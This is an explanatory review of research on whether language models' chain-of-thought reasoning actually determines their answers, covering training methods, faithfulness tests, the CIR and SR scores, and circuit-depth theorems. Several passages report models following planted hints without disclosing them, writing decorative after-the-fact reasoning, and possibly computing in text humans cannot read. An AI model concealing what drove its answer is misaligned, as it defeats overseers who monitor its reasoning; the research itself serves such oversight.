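# How training determines whether a language model's reasoning changes its answer

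## What it means for reasoning to change an answer

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that a large language model produces between a question and its final answer. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, so the model can use its written reasoning when it answers. In 2022, researchers found that asking models for step-by-step solutions raised accuracy on many tasks, and developers have since made written reasoning part of training.

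Sometimes the model works the problem out in writing and takes its answer from that working, as the gain in accuracy suggests. At other times it would have given the same answer if the working had been deleted or replaced with different working. Which of these happens depends largely on how hard the question is for the model and how developers trained it.

Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether it changed the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) includes a word problem in which 30% of a people called the Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. It wrote that 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and answered 7.2%. Suppose two models give this same response. We then change 24% to 20% in each text, delete what follows and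 let each model continue. Model A multiplies 0.20 by 0.3 and answers 6%. Model B still answers 7.2%, because it had computed the product directly from the question. Only model A's answer depended on the written reasoning, although the two original transcripts were identical.

Causal reliance is the degree to which the final answer depends on the content of the written reasoning. Model B's reasoning is correct but decorative, meaning that one could remove or alter it without changing the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) argue more generally in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* that nobody can establish reliance from transcripts alone, and one has to alter the text and see whether the answer changes.

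### How models learn to write reasoning

In pretraining, all these models learn to predict the next token in a large body of text. Later training methods differ mainly in which part of the output determines the training signal.

Instruction tuning turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train the model on sample responses and then adjust it with human feedback. They usually do this through a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences to score responses. Chua and Evans (2025) note in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that this score often covers both the reasoning and the answer. Such training favours reasoning that people like to read, whether or not it contributed to the answer.

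An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple formula: the reward is 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. When the verifier is a program, such as one that compares a number with the known solution or runs code against test cases, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, with an additional, equally weighted reward for placing the reasoning between the right tags.

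The algorithm was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each question, it samples a group of responses, sixteen in this case, and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If four of the sixteen are right, and all sixteen have the right format, the average reward for accuracy is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right response then scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The score applies to the whole response, so in a right response, training reinforces a sentence that didn't contribute to the answer as much as the sentence that solved the problem.

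After R1-Zero, the company built DeepSeek-R1, whose training added sample reasoning written in a conversational style, a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, and reward models for general requests, one of which scored both the reasoning and the answer for harmful content. R1's results therefore can't be attributed to outcome reward alone.

A process reward is the sum of the scores given to the intermediate steps. To get these scores, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to mark the first seriously wrong step in a solution. The researchers labelled every step before it correct, labelled that step and all later ones incorrect, and trained a reward model on the labels. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed reward hacking,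 in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, observe that prominent published recipes for reasoning models reward mainly the outcome.

Distillation needs no reward to train the student model. Developers collect reasoning and answers from a teacher model and train the student to reproduce them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the most widely studied family, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, whose Qwen2.5-based members have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and learned from about 800,000 samples that DeepSeek curated with R1. Distillation overlaps a little with other methods. Uesato and colleagues class the imitation of human-written solutions as process-based supervision, since every step serves as a target.

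### Four questions about the same text

Researchers often use the term "faithfulness" to discuss this topic. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning faithful if the text accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction. The term covers at least four questions, and their answers can differ for the same text.

Causal reliance means that the answer depends on the reasoning text, and it has two senses. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates whether a model needs its reasoning from whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes afterwards. A model might be able to reach the correct answer of 7.2% without writing any reasoning, but still give a wrong answer when 20% is planted in its reasoning.

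Disclosure means that the text states what moved the answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that either reliance or disclosure can occur without much of the other. They planted hints toward a randomly chosen option and tracked the probability of the model's final answer across reasoning steps. In two small distilled models, the text often influenced the answer by leading toward the hinted option, but never acknowledged the hint. In QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, some texts honestly credited the hint but made little difference to the answer, since the probability of the hinted option was high from the start and stayed roughly level.

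Reasoning can also be judged by whether its text logically entails the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls this validity and treats it as separate from a correct result. Validity is hard to check in ordinary prose, so Puduppully and colleagues used synthetic word problems for which a program can verify every step. They trained small models only on valid solutions of up to fifteen operations, then tested them on longer problems. On the hardest ones, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid derivation, and more than half of those derivations had correct syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

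That figure needs careful interpretation because the checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even when the two quantities happen to be equal. Answers can also be correct by chance, since all arithmetic in these problems is modulo 23, and a program that always answers zero scores about 15%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a much lower rate in a different setting. Of 237 traces, 24 reached a correct answer despite containing an error, and only two of those 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer.

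Validity and reliance are also independent. Model B's derivation entails its answer but plays no part in producing it. Puduppully and colleagues found the opposite case when they trained models on solutions with 10% of the tokens shuffled in the sentences leading up to the end. None of these models' text passed the checker, yet they answered 83.9% of twenty-operation problems correctly, compared with 83.3% for models trained on clean solutions. Models trained on solutions to other problems scored 16.5%. Text about the right problem evidently helped, even though it was too garbled to count as a derivation.

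The remaining question is whether the model keeps writing after its answer has settled. Lanham and colleagues call such text post-hoc reasoning. A model may need its first five lines to reach an answer and then write twenty more that don't change it, so it can rely on its reasoning and still write more than it needs. When the answer's probability stays flat during the reasoning, Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign, but not as proof, that the answer was in place before the reasoning began, since text written after the answer has settled can still describe the model's actual grounds.

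Jia and colleagues instead ask for three properties: the text should determine the answer (sufficiency), it should capture everything in the prompt that is relevant to the answer (completeness), and the answer should depend causally on it (necessity). They stress that these properties are logically independent. Necessity is the same as causal reliance. Completeness is close to disclosure, but it concerns information rather than acknowledgement. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, also ask whether an outside monitor can use the text. When they studied models analysing code for security flaws, they found some causal evidence that an internal signal linked to a reasoning step affected the verdict. But a jury of language models that had the code, the reasoning and the reference answer graded only 42% of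 the analyses correctly. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. In this study, evidence linking a model to its text did not show that a reader could use the text.

### The basic tests

Most of the standard tests of whether a model relies on its reasoning go back to Lanham and colleagues, who worked with a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The assistant's reasoning averaged four sentences. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training allowed responses of more than 32,000 tokens, so researchers now apply these tests to much longer reasoning.

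In early answering, the researcher cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer from what it has written so far. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning before the first sentence and after each one, then counted how often the answer matched the one the model gave after the complete reasoning. If the answer is the same with no reasoning at all, the reasoning did not change it. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Reasoning can also affect answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than those in any other set except algebra.

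In the test with inserted mistakes, a separate language model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning so that it contains an error, and the model under test continues from there. In the Huhulian problem, the error was the 20% shown above. The model then reached 6%, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%. A changed answer shows that the model was using the text, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the model may have ignored the error or corrected it. Researchers also alter the model's internal state instead of its text. An answer-flip test alters either one and checks whether the final answer changes.

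Reasoning might improve accuracy even if its content were irrelevant, because every extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning with filler, in the form of strings of dots. They found no gain in accuracy over answering directly, which suggested that the content mattered. That result no longer holds for recent large models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 54% to 72% on sums that involve one remembered fact, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. An improvement after written reasoning therefore does not by itself show that such a model used what it wrote. Lanham and colleagues also reworded the reasoning to test whether its exact phrasing carried a hidden code, and accuracy hardly changed.

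Planting a hint in a prompt tests whether a model's reasoning mentions the hint when it influences the answer. The method comes from Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts and found that models followed them while giving other reasons for their answers. In one version, which *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reproduces, the user says that a randomly chosen option is probably correct and asks what the model thinks.

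Chua and Evans first look for questions on which a hint switches a model's answer. For example, a model answers "Mississippian" when asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash, but answers "Hohokam" when told that a Stanford professor favours that option. A second model then judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. In one response, the tested model wrote that it "should respect the professor's choice", while in another it wrote only that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds. With the professor hint, DeepSeek-R1 described the influence in 59% of switched answers, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but lacks the reasoning training. Models also switch answers for no evident reason in 1% to 5% of cases, so the test works only with hints that cause clearly more switches than that.

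Reasoning can affect a model's answer even when it doesn't mention a hint that the model was given, as Zaman and Srivastava (2025) show in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. In the three small models they tested first, at least 80% of the reasoning texts that accompanied a switched answer didn't mention the hint. Replacing those texts with three dots changed the answer in more than a fifth of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. They also tried making the model unlearn single reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. One model scored relatively high on the dots test and low on the unlearning test, while another showed the reverse.

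No single test can establish whether a model's reasoning changes its answer. Lanham and colleagues designed each of their tests to rule out one way the reasoning text could mislead. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that tests on the whole text can show that the answer depends on the reasoning, but not how that dependence is spread over the individual steps.

### Two scores, CIR and SR

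Early answering yields a series of answers or probabilities, one for each cut. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, condense the series into a single number, the Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let p_k be the probability that the model gives to its own final answer after the first k tokens of its reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

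CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

Here JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. Each probability counts as a weighted coin, which comes up "this answer" with probability p and "anything else" with probability 1 − p. For two such coins,

JS(p, q) = h((p + q)/2) − (h(p) + h(q))/2, where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

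The divergence is 0 when the coins are the same and at most ln 2, about 0.69, when they are opposites.

Yu and colleagues cut at every token, or at every tenth of the text when they need to save computation, but four cuts are enough to show how CIR behaves. Suppose the probability of the final answer runs 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9. The average of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, and h(0.5) is 0.693, while h(0.1) and h(0.9) are both 0.325. The divergence at each of the first three cuts is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. At the last cut it is 0, because the text is complete. CIR is the average over the four cuts, 1.104/4, or about 0.28. (With base-2 logarithms the same series gives 0.40, so scores are comparable only if they use the same base.) Now suppose the series is 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.90. The divergences are about 0.0005, 0.0001, 0 and 0, and CIR is practically 0 because the model was nearly as sure of its answer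 at the first cut as at the end.

The average also makes the score sensitive to timing. A series of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 has the same jump as the first example but gives a CIR of only 0.09, because the jump comes early and the rest of the text adds nothing. A low CIR can therefore mean either that the reasoning had no effect or that it had its effect early and then continued.

The companion score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer wherever it appears word for word in the reasoning, then give the rest to a separate verifier model, mostly GPT-4o-mini. The verifier answers twice, once with the question and the reasoning and once with only the reasoning. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ, and a task's score is the average over its questions. The Huhulian derivation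 should score 1, because it states that the answer is 24% of 30%, which a reader can calculate without seeing the question. A text that only proposes to combine the two percentages and pick the matching option would probably score 0.

Yu and colleagues introduced both SR and CIR because a text can be easy to check without affecting the model's answer, and a text that does affect the answer can be too vague to check. Models A and B, for example, wrote the same words, so they have the same SR. Their CIR would differ if model A's probabilities followed the series that jumps at the end and model B's followed the one that hardly moves. Yu and colleagues also tried both scores as training rewards.

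## Theory: when a correct answer requires the reasoning, and what outcome reward pays for

Some problems can't be solved reliably by any transformer (the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models) without intermediate text, however it is trained, so a model that solves them must rely on the text it wrote. A model can solve other problems without relying on such text, and whether it learns to rely on it depends on which responses training rewards.

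### The ceiling of a task

A transformer produces each token in one forward pass, which is a run through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions at once, and the computation at each position uses only what the layer below produced for that position and earlier ones. A three-layer model can therefore put an intermediate result through at most three rounds of processing before it outputs the token. A longer prompt adds positions, which the model processes in parallel, but no rounds. The model gets more rounds only by writing a token and using it as input to the next pass.

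*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a limit on accuracy. It treats the forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates whose depth is the longest path from input to output. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that circuits from a class called TC⁰ can compute anything a forward pass computes. Their result assumes a fixed number of layers, a context whose length is polynomial in the input length n, and internal numbers with on the order of log n bits. TC⁰ circuits have constant depth, and their number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length. They can count because they may contain majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. He and colleagues call such circuits shallow.

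The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it:

ceiling(d, s) = the highest Pr[C(x) = y(x)] over all circuits C with depth at most d and at most n^s gates

Here x is a random input from the task, y(x) is its correct answer, and the circuit may use random bits. The limits d and s have to be set first, because at any single input length a large enough circuit could store every answer in a table. Running a transformer a constant number of times still amounts to a shallow circuit, so the ceiling also applies to a model that writes ten tokens of reasoning however long the problem is.

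If the ceiling is 1, a single pass can in principle do the whole task. He and colleagues call a task average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 1 by some fixed margin on long inputs, and maximally serial if the ceiling is practically equal to the accuracy of guessing. An older, weaker definition requires only that every shallow circuit fail on some input. A task can meet that definition without requiring reasoning in practice, because the failures may be so rare that a model without reasoning still answers nearly every input correctly.

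### Three theorems

The Necessity theorem limits how accurate a model can be after someone erases its reasoning, which means replacing it with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as dots or a copy of the question. A shallow circuit could have produced the replacement, and the model needs only one more pass to answer, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. If the ceiling on a task is 30%, a model that is right 95% of the time must lose at least 65 percentage points.

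The Depth theorem follows from the first. If a shallow procedure could write reasoning that closely resembled the model's own, swapping it in would lower accuracy only slightly. But the swap is a form of erasing, so the resulting accuracy is at most the ceiling. The average distance between the imitation and the real reasoning must therefore be at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling, where distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the procedure and the model assign to any set of texts. This means that reasoning that lifts a model above the ceiling must build on itself over a number of steps that grows with the problem. For the same reason, no training method can compress the reasoning for a serial task into a fixed number of tokens without losing accuracy.

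The Locality theorem shows that a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the finished reasoning at least as accurately as the model does. This is because the model produces its answer in one pass over those two texts, and all the serial work is complete by the time the reasoning ends.

The proofs hold however a model is trained, because they bound what a transformer can compute with any weights. They don't require the reasoning to be readable or honest, so a model could do its serial computation in a code people can't read. They also extend to designs that feed an internal vector back into the network in place of a token. In such a model, the serial computation has to happen through the sequence of vectors, and the visible text may contain none of it.

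### A task with a known ceiling

Applying the theorems requires a task with a known ceiling. He et al. used running products in A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects. For example, take five cards in the order ABCDE and two of the 60 possible moves. Move F takes the first card to third place, and move L takes the third card to fifth place. The sequence F, L, F, L changes the order to BCADE, BCDEA, CDBEA and then CDEAB. A model that writes down each arrangement can work out the next one from just the latest arrangement and the next move. Without written reasoning, it has to combine all the moves in one pass.

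Counting how often each move occurs isn't enough here because order matters: the same four moves in the order F, F, L, L end in CAEBD. Counting is enough for addition modulo 60, where the terms can come in any order, so the ceiling of that task is 1. Counting also helps with S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, but less. A shallow circuit can count the odd permutations, work out which half of the group contains the result and guess within that half, which raises the ceiling from 1/120 to 1/60. A5 allows no such shortcut, and its ceiling is 1/60, the rate of blind guessing, plus a term that shrinks toward zero as inputs get longer.

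This ceiling depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which was widely believed but still open when He and colleagues wrote in September 2026. NC¹ contains circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of n. Products in A5 are as hard as any problem in NC¹, so under the conjecture every shallow circuit must fail on some of them. To show that circuits fail on nearly all of them, the proof makes a fixed input look random by inserting random moves that cancel out. If a shallow circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random inputs, the right answer for any input could be recovered from the pattern of the circuit's outputs on many randomized copies. Shallow circuits could then solve every input, which the conjecture rules out.

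He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to write the running products, and these models were always right on problems of up to 128 moves. When they replaced this reasoning with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. They also continued training partly trained models with three reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, that rewarded only the final answer. On 32-move problems, these models scored 71% to 80% with their reasoning and 1.4% to 1.9% without it.

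Other models learned to answer directly, with the correct running product as a training target at every position. The number of moves they could track grew with the number of layers, from about eight with two layers to about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Longer inputs did not extend this range.

The researchers also gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a version of the problem in words, which described the rotations of an object with 60 named orientations. With at most 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the largest model got 62% right after four rotations and 29% after eight. With filler in place of the reasoning, no model got more than 3% right.

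### Erasing and shuffling on mathematics problems

The ceilings of ordinary mathematics benchmarks are unknown, but we can measure how much accuracy falls when a model's reasoning is erased. He et al. let three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models and Qwen3-32B finish reasoning, edited the text, and then forced an immediate answer with no chance to resume reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, replacing the reasoning with filler lowered accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.33 and was highest for the largest model. On two years of the AIME, a harder competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 and 0.69.

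These losses show strong reliance on the text as a whole, but they don't show that every sentence matters. The researchers also kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the 2024 AIME. With the first 25% of the text, the model answered 13% of the problems correctly, and the retained text already contained the correct answer in 16% of cases. These figures rose to 33% and 38% with half the text, and to 60% and 68% with three quarters of it. Accuracy thus rose roughly in step with how often the retained text contained the answer, and on many problems the answer appeared well before the end of the reasoning.

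Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045 on any of these models and benchmarks. This is consistent with the Locality theorem, by which the model needs only one pass over the finished text to answer and doesn't have to follow the argument again. It can find the sentence that states the result wherever that sentence appears. The order of the sentences could still have been essential while the model was writing them.

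Shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as deleting the text. Accuracy fell to 0 on AIME and 0.33 on MATH-500, even though the answer was still intact in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts. He and colleagues explain that putting the tokens back in order would take serial work. However, in their theory they also construct two transformers that write identical reasoning, yet after a shuffle one keeps perfect accuracy while the other does no better than guessing. A loss after shuffling can therefore come from the way a particular model reads unusual text, and only a loss after erasing shows that the model needed the content.

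The pattern was the same in most of the Qwen3 models that the researchers trained with GRPO. They rewarded some of these models for correct answers and gave others random rewards. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 early and late in two training runs.

| Starting model | Reward | Training steps | Full reasoning | Filler | Sentences shuffled | Tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | correct answer | 45 | 0.853 | 0.266 | 0.839 | 0.271 |
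| Qwen3-8B | correct answer | 255 | 0.782 | 0.188 | 0.690 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | random | 30 | 0.615 | 0.306 | 0.594 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | random | 300 | 0.644 | 0.286 | 0.616 | 0.280 |

In the run with the correct reward, the loss from filler was 0.59 at both points. With the random reward, it rose from 0.31 to 0.36. A reward that carries no information about the answer can't have taught the model to use its reasoning, so most of the reliance in that run probably came from earlier training and the difficulty of the problems. The two runs started from different models, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of the rewards. He et al. also left three of 22 checkpoints out of their comparison because the forced answer didn't depend on the reasoning at all. Two of these came from longer runs with the random reward and one from a run that rewarded only format. Their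 accuracy stayed at 1%, 2% and 32.5% however the reasoning was changed.

### Below the ceiling

The theorems put an upper limit on accuracy without reasoning. They do not determine how much accuracy a model loses without its reasoning on a task that a single pass could have solved, and the experiments include several such cases. Small transformers that had learned to write running sums modulo 60 dropped to chance accuracy when the sums were erased, although the theorems allow perfect accuracy on that task without them. Models of the same design that had learned to answer directly solved it with 128 terms, so training determined whether the answer depended on the written sums.

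Something similar happened with A5. Four-layer models could learn to track about 30 moves in one pass, yet four-layer models trained with written reasoning fell to chance on sequences of eight moves without it. Limited depth did not make that loss unavoidable, nor the failure of the Qwen3 models on four rotations. The Qwen3 models failed equally without their reasoning on addition modulo 60, where He and colleagues had expected almost no loss. In another experiment, small models that wrote running products only at regular intervals never did better than chance. In theory, a model could skip every second product, because combining two moves with a known arrangement takes only a fixed amount of work, but these models evidently failed to learn this.

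The theorems are also asymptotic. They describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't give the input length at which a particular model must start writing out its reasoning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the depth of real models. It counts adding or multiplying two numbers as one step, and summing four numbers as two steps, since the two pairs can be added in parallel. For Google's Gemma 3 models, one forward pass has a depth of at most 4,490 steps in the smallest version and 11,662 in the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the bound for the largest model.

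These are upper bounds, since nobody knows the shallowest circuit that would compute the same function. Many of the steps also go into routine operations such as summing long lists of numbers, so a model can't use all 11,662 for a chain of deductions. Still, the figures leave room for a good deal of unwritten calculation. A two-step word problem needs far fewer steps, and no one has shown that a typical AIME problem would use them all. The gains from filler that Brauer and colleagues found in DeepSeek V3 are also compatible with the theory, because filler adds parallel computation and can help wherever a model was performing below the limit the theory sets.

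Within this range, training determines whether a model computes the answer internally and writes reasoning that doesn't affect it, or learns to take the answer from the reasoning text.

### What outcome reward reinforces

Suppose GRPO samples four responses to one question and the verifier accepts the first two. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. GRPO computes a score for each response, called its advantage, by subtracting the mean from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives +1, +1, −1 and −1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula in its analysis. If the first response derives its answer line by line, while the second gives a guess the model would have made anyway and adds a plausible derivation, both still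 receive +1. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) does not divide by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +0.5 and −0.5, but the derived answer and the guess still receive the same advantage.

If all four responses are right, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. For this reason, when He et al. first tried reinforcement learning on small transformers that already had perfect accuracy, the training left the models unchanged.

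A preference for reliance can arise only over many samples, if responses that use the reasoning are right more often. Wen and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind about correct reasoning. They assume that the group of responses is large and that correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α, which is higher than the probability β for incorrect reasoning. If p is the share of responses with correct reasoning and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected advantages are

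correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

The first is positive and the second is negative, so on average training makes correct reasoning more common. But reasoning can be correct without affecting the answer, as model B's was in the Huhulian problem, and under this theorem model B would receive the same advantage as model A.

The algebra works for any division of responses into two kinds, so it can also illustrate the pressure towards reliance, which Wen and colleagues did not study. Suppose half of the responses rely on the reasoning, and a model is right 90% of the time without reasoning and 92% with it. The average reward is 0.91 and the standard deviation 0.286, so relying on the reasoning has an expected advantage of 0.01/0.286, or about 0.03. If accuracy on harder questions is 20% without reasoning and 80% with it, the average reward and the standard deviation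 are both 0.5, and the expected advantage is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, about seventeen times as large. In a group of sixteen responses to an easy question, the eight that rely on the reasoning would include 7.36 right answers on average and the other eight 7.2, a difference that chance could easily hide. For a hard question, the averages would be 6.4 and 1.6.

In this illustration, outcome reward reinforces reliance on reasoning roughly in proportion to the accuracy that reliance adds. This fits the observation that models depend more on their reasoning when a question is hard for them. If reasoning made answers worse, training would teach the model to ignore it. Outcome reward also doesn't penalize extra text, so reasoning that neither helps nor harms can stay.

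### A proof that outcome reward can teach reasoning

The gap that drives training is between responses the model already produces, so it may be close to zero even when good reasoning would help a lot. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simple puzzle. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains of n points in scrambled order, then gives a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the starting point's chain. Under the same conjecture as before, no transformer of fixed depth can do this reliably in one pass on long chains, but a single-layer transformer can do it by writing one point after another.

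Several strategies earn the full reward. A model can walk straight to the end of the chain, or it can step mostly backwards and sometimes forwards, and take arbitrarily long to arrive. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training still leads to the direct walk if a fixed share of the training problems start close to the end of a chain. The training time this takes grows with the square of n. If all the problems start far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

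An untrained model occasionally jumps to an unrelated point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. On a long problem, almost every attempt contains a jump, so the model is right about half the time whether or not its other steps were sensible, and good steps get no more reward on average than bad ones. On a short problem, one or two good steps often decide the result, so good steps tend to get more reward.

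The proof covers a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, exact gradients and a slight initial preference for stepping forwards. The same condition mattered in experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations. Accuracy on the most complex problems, level 15, was 52.9% after training only on that level, 96.2% after training on an even mixture of levels 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mixture that stopped at level 10. Another language model classified 100 of the trained model's correct solutions to a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies. It labelled 98 of them as tracing the chain back and then computing the values in order. The text therefore followed an efficient method, but the researchers did not alter it to see whether the answers changed.

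### Information about the steps

Fan and colleagues approach outcome reward through information theory, in a setting where the model judges solutions instead of producing them. It receives a problem and a solution divided into steps, writes out its thoughts, labels each step as valid or invalid, and gives a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the step labels earn nothing. The question is whether training on verdicts alone makes the written thoughts more informative about the steps. Their bound is

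I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(P) − H(D | Y, R)

Z is the written thought, Y is whether each step is actually valid, D is whether the solution's final answer is correct, and R is the model's internal representation before it starts writing. P is the error rate of the verdicts. H is uncertainty in bits, and h is the function from the CIR formula, here with base-2 logarithms. The left side is how much information about the steps the thought adds to R.

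The proof has two stages. First, the verdict depends only on R and Z, so if R leaves the outcome uncertain and the verdicts are mostly right, Z must supply the missing information about the outcome. Second, if the validity of the steps nearly determines the outcome, that information must largely be about the steps. For example, suppose R leaves two outcomes equally likely (1 bit of uncertainty), the verdicts are wrong 10% of the time (h is 0.47), and 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain once the steps are known. The thought must then carry at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits about the steps.

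This guarantee fails when the input offers a shortcut. If R alone predicts the outcome with 90% confidence, the first term falls to 0.47 and the bound drops below zero, so the thought need not contain anything about the steps. Fan and colleagues saw signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose verdicts improved quickly while its score for locating the first wrong step peaked early and then declined. Because a counterpart distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved on both, they conclude that the method also needs a model that already tends to check step by step.

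Inaccurate verdicts also weaken the bound. In the example, an error rate of 25% would leave only 0.09 bits. A loose connection between steps and outcome weakens it too. An agent that searches the web can fail because it never looked in the right place, even though it took no wrong steps. On agent tasks, training on verdicts raised accuracy at locating the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. On mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, two models gained 13.9 and 24.9 points on a related score.

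The argument works only if R has lost some information about the problem or the solution. The two texts together determine whether the answer is right, so if R preserved both completely, H(D | R) would be zero and the bound would be empty. This would be true even if no single pass could carry out the check, because entropy measures what a representation determines, regardless of how hard it is to compute. Lost information is therefore a different condition from limited depth, which the ceiling theorems rely on. The bound shows what the thought must contain if training reaches a low error rate, but it doesn't show that training will reach one.

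The experiments support this more directly. When Fan and colleagues asked the model for labels and a verdict without any written thought, training raised its score on the steps by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it wrote its thoughts first. They also trained the same starting model to solve problems, again rewarding only right answers. Its score for finding errors in other solutions fell slightly, from 63.8 to 62.8, whereas the model trained on verdicts reached 77.7. Outcome reward improved step checking when the rewarded verdict depended on it, but not when the reward was for correct solutions.

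## Early-answer tests: how soon trained models settle on an answer

If outcome reward reinforces reliance on reasoning only as far as the reasoning adds accuracy, and doesn't penalize extra text, then models trained with it should settle on an answer early for easy questions and keep writing. For hard questions, they should settle late. Researchers have tested this on finished models by checking, at many points in the reasoning, which answer the model already favours. These tests show when a model settles on an answer, but they are weaker evidence about which training method is responsible, because finished models differ in many other ways.

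### Three predictions from the same text

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at successive points and made three separate predictions of its final choice from the text up to each point. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge benchmark, mainly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

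One prediction comes from forced answering, also called early answering. The researchers insert the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening of an answer, so that the next token should be a letter from A to D. The probabilities of the four letters show which option the model is most likely to choose at that point, and how likely it is to choose it.

Another early-answer test uses a probe, which doesn't require the model to answer. The probe takes the activations at one layer for every token so far, weights some tokens more than others, and outputs a probability for each option. Boppana and colleagues trained it on reasoning cut at random lengths, with the model's own eventual answer as the target. Averaged over all positions in R1's reasoning on held-out MMLU questions, it predicted the final answer 88% of the time. A simpler probe that used only one token's activations did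 so 32% of the time. When they trained the weighted probe on random labels, it scored 28%, about chance. They take this as a sign that the probe picks up information already in the model and doesn't work out the answer itself.

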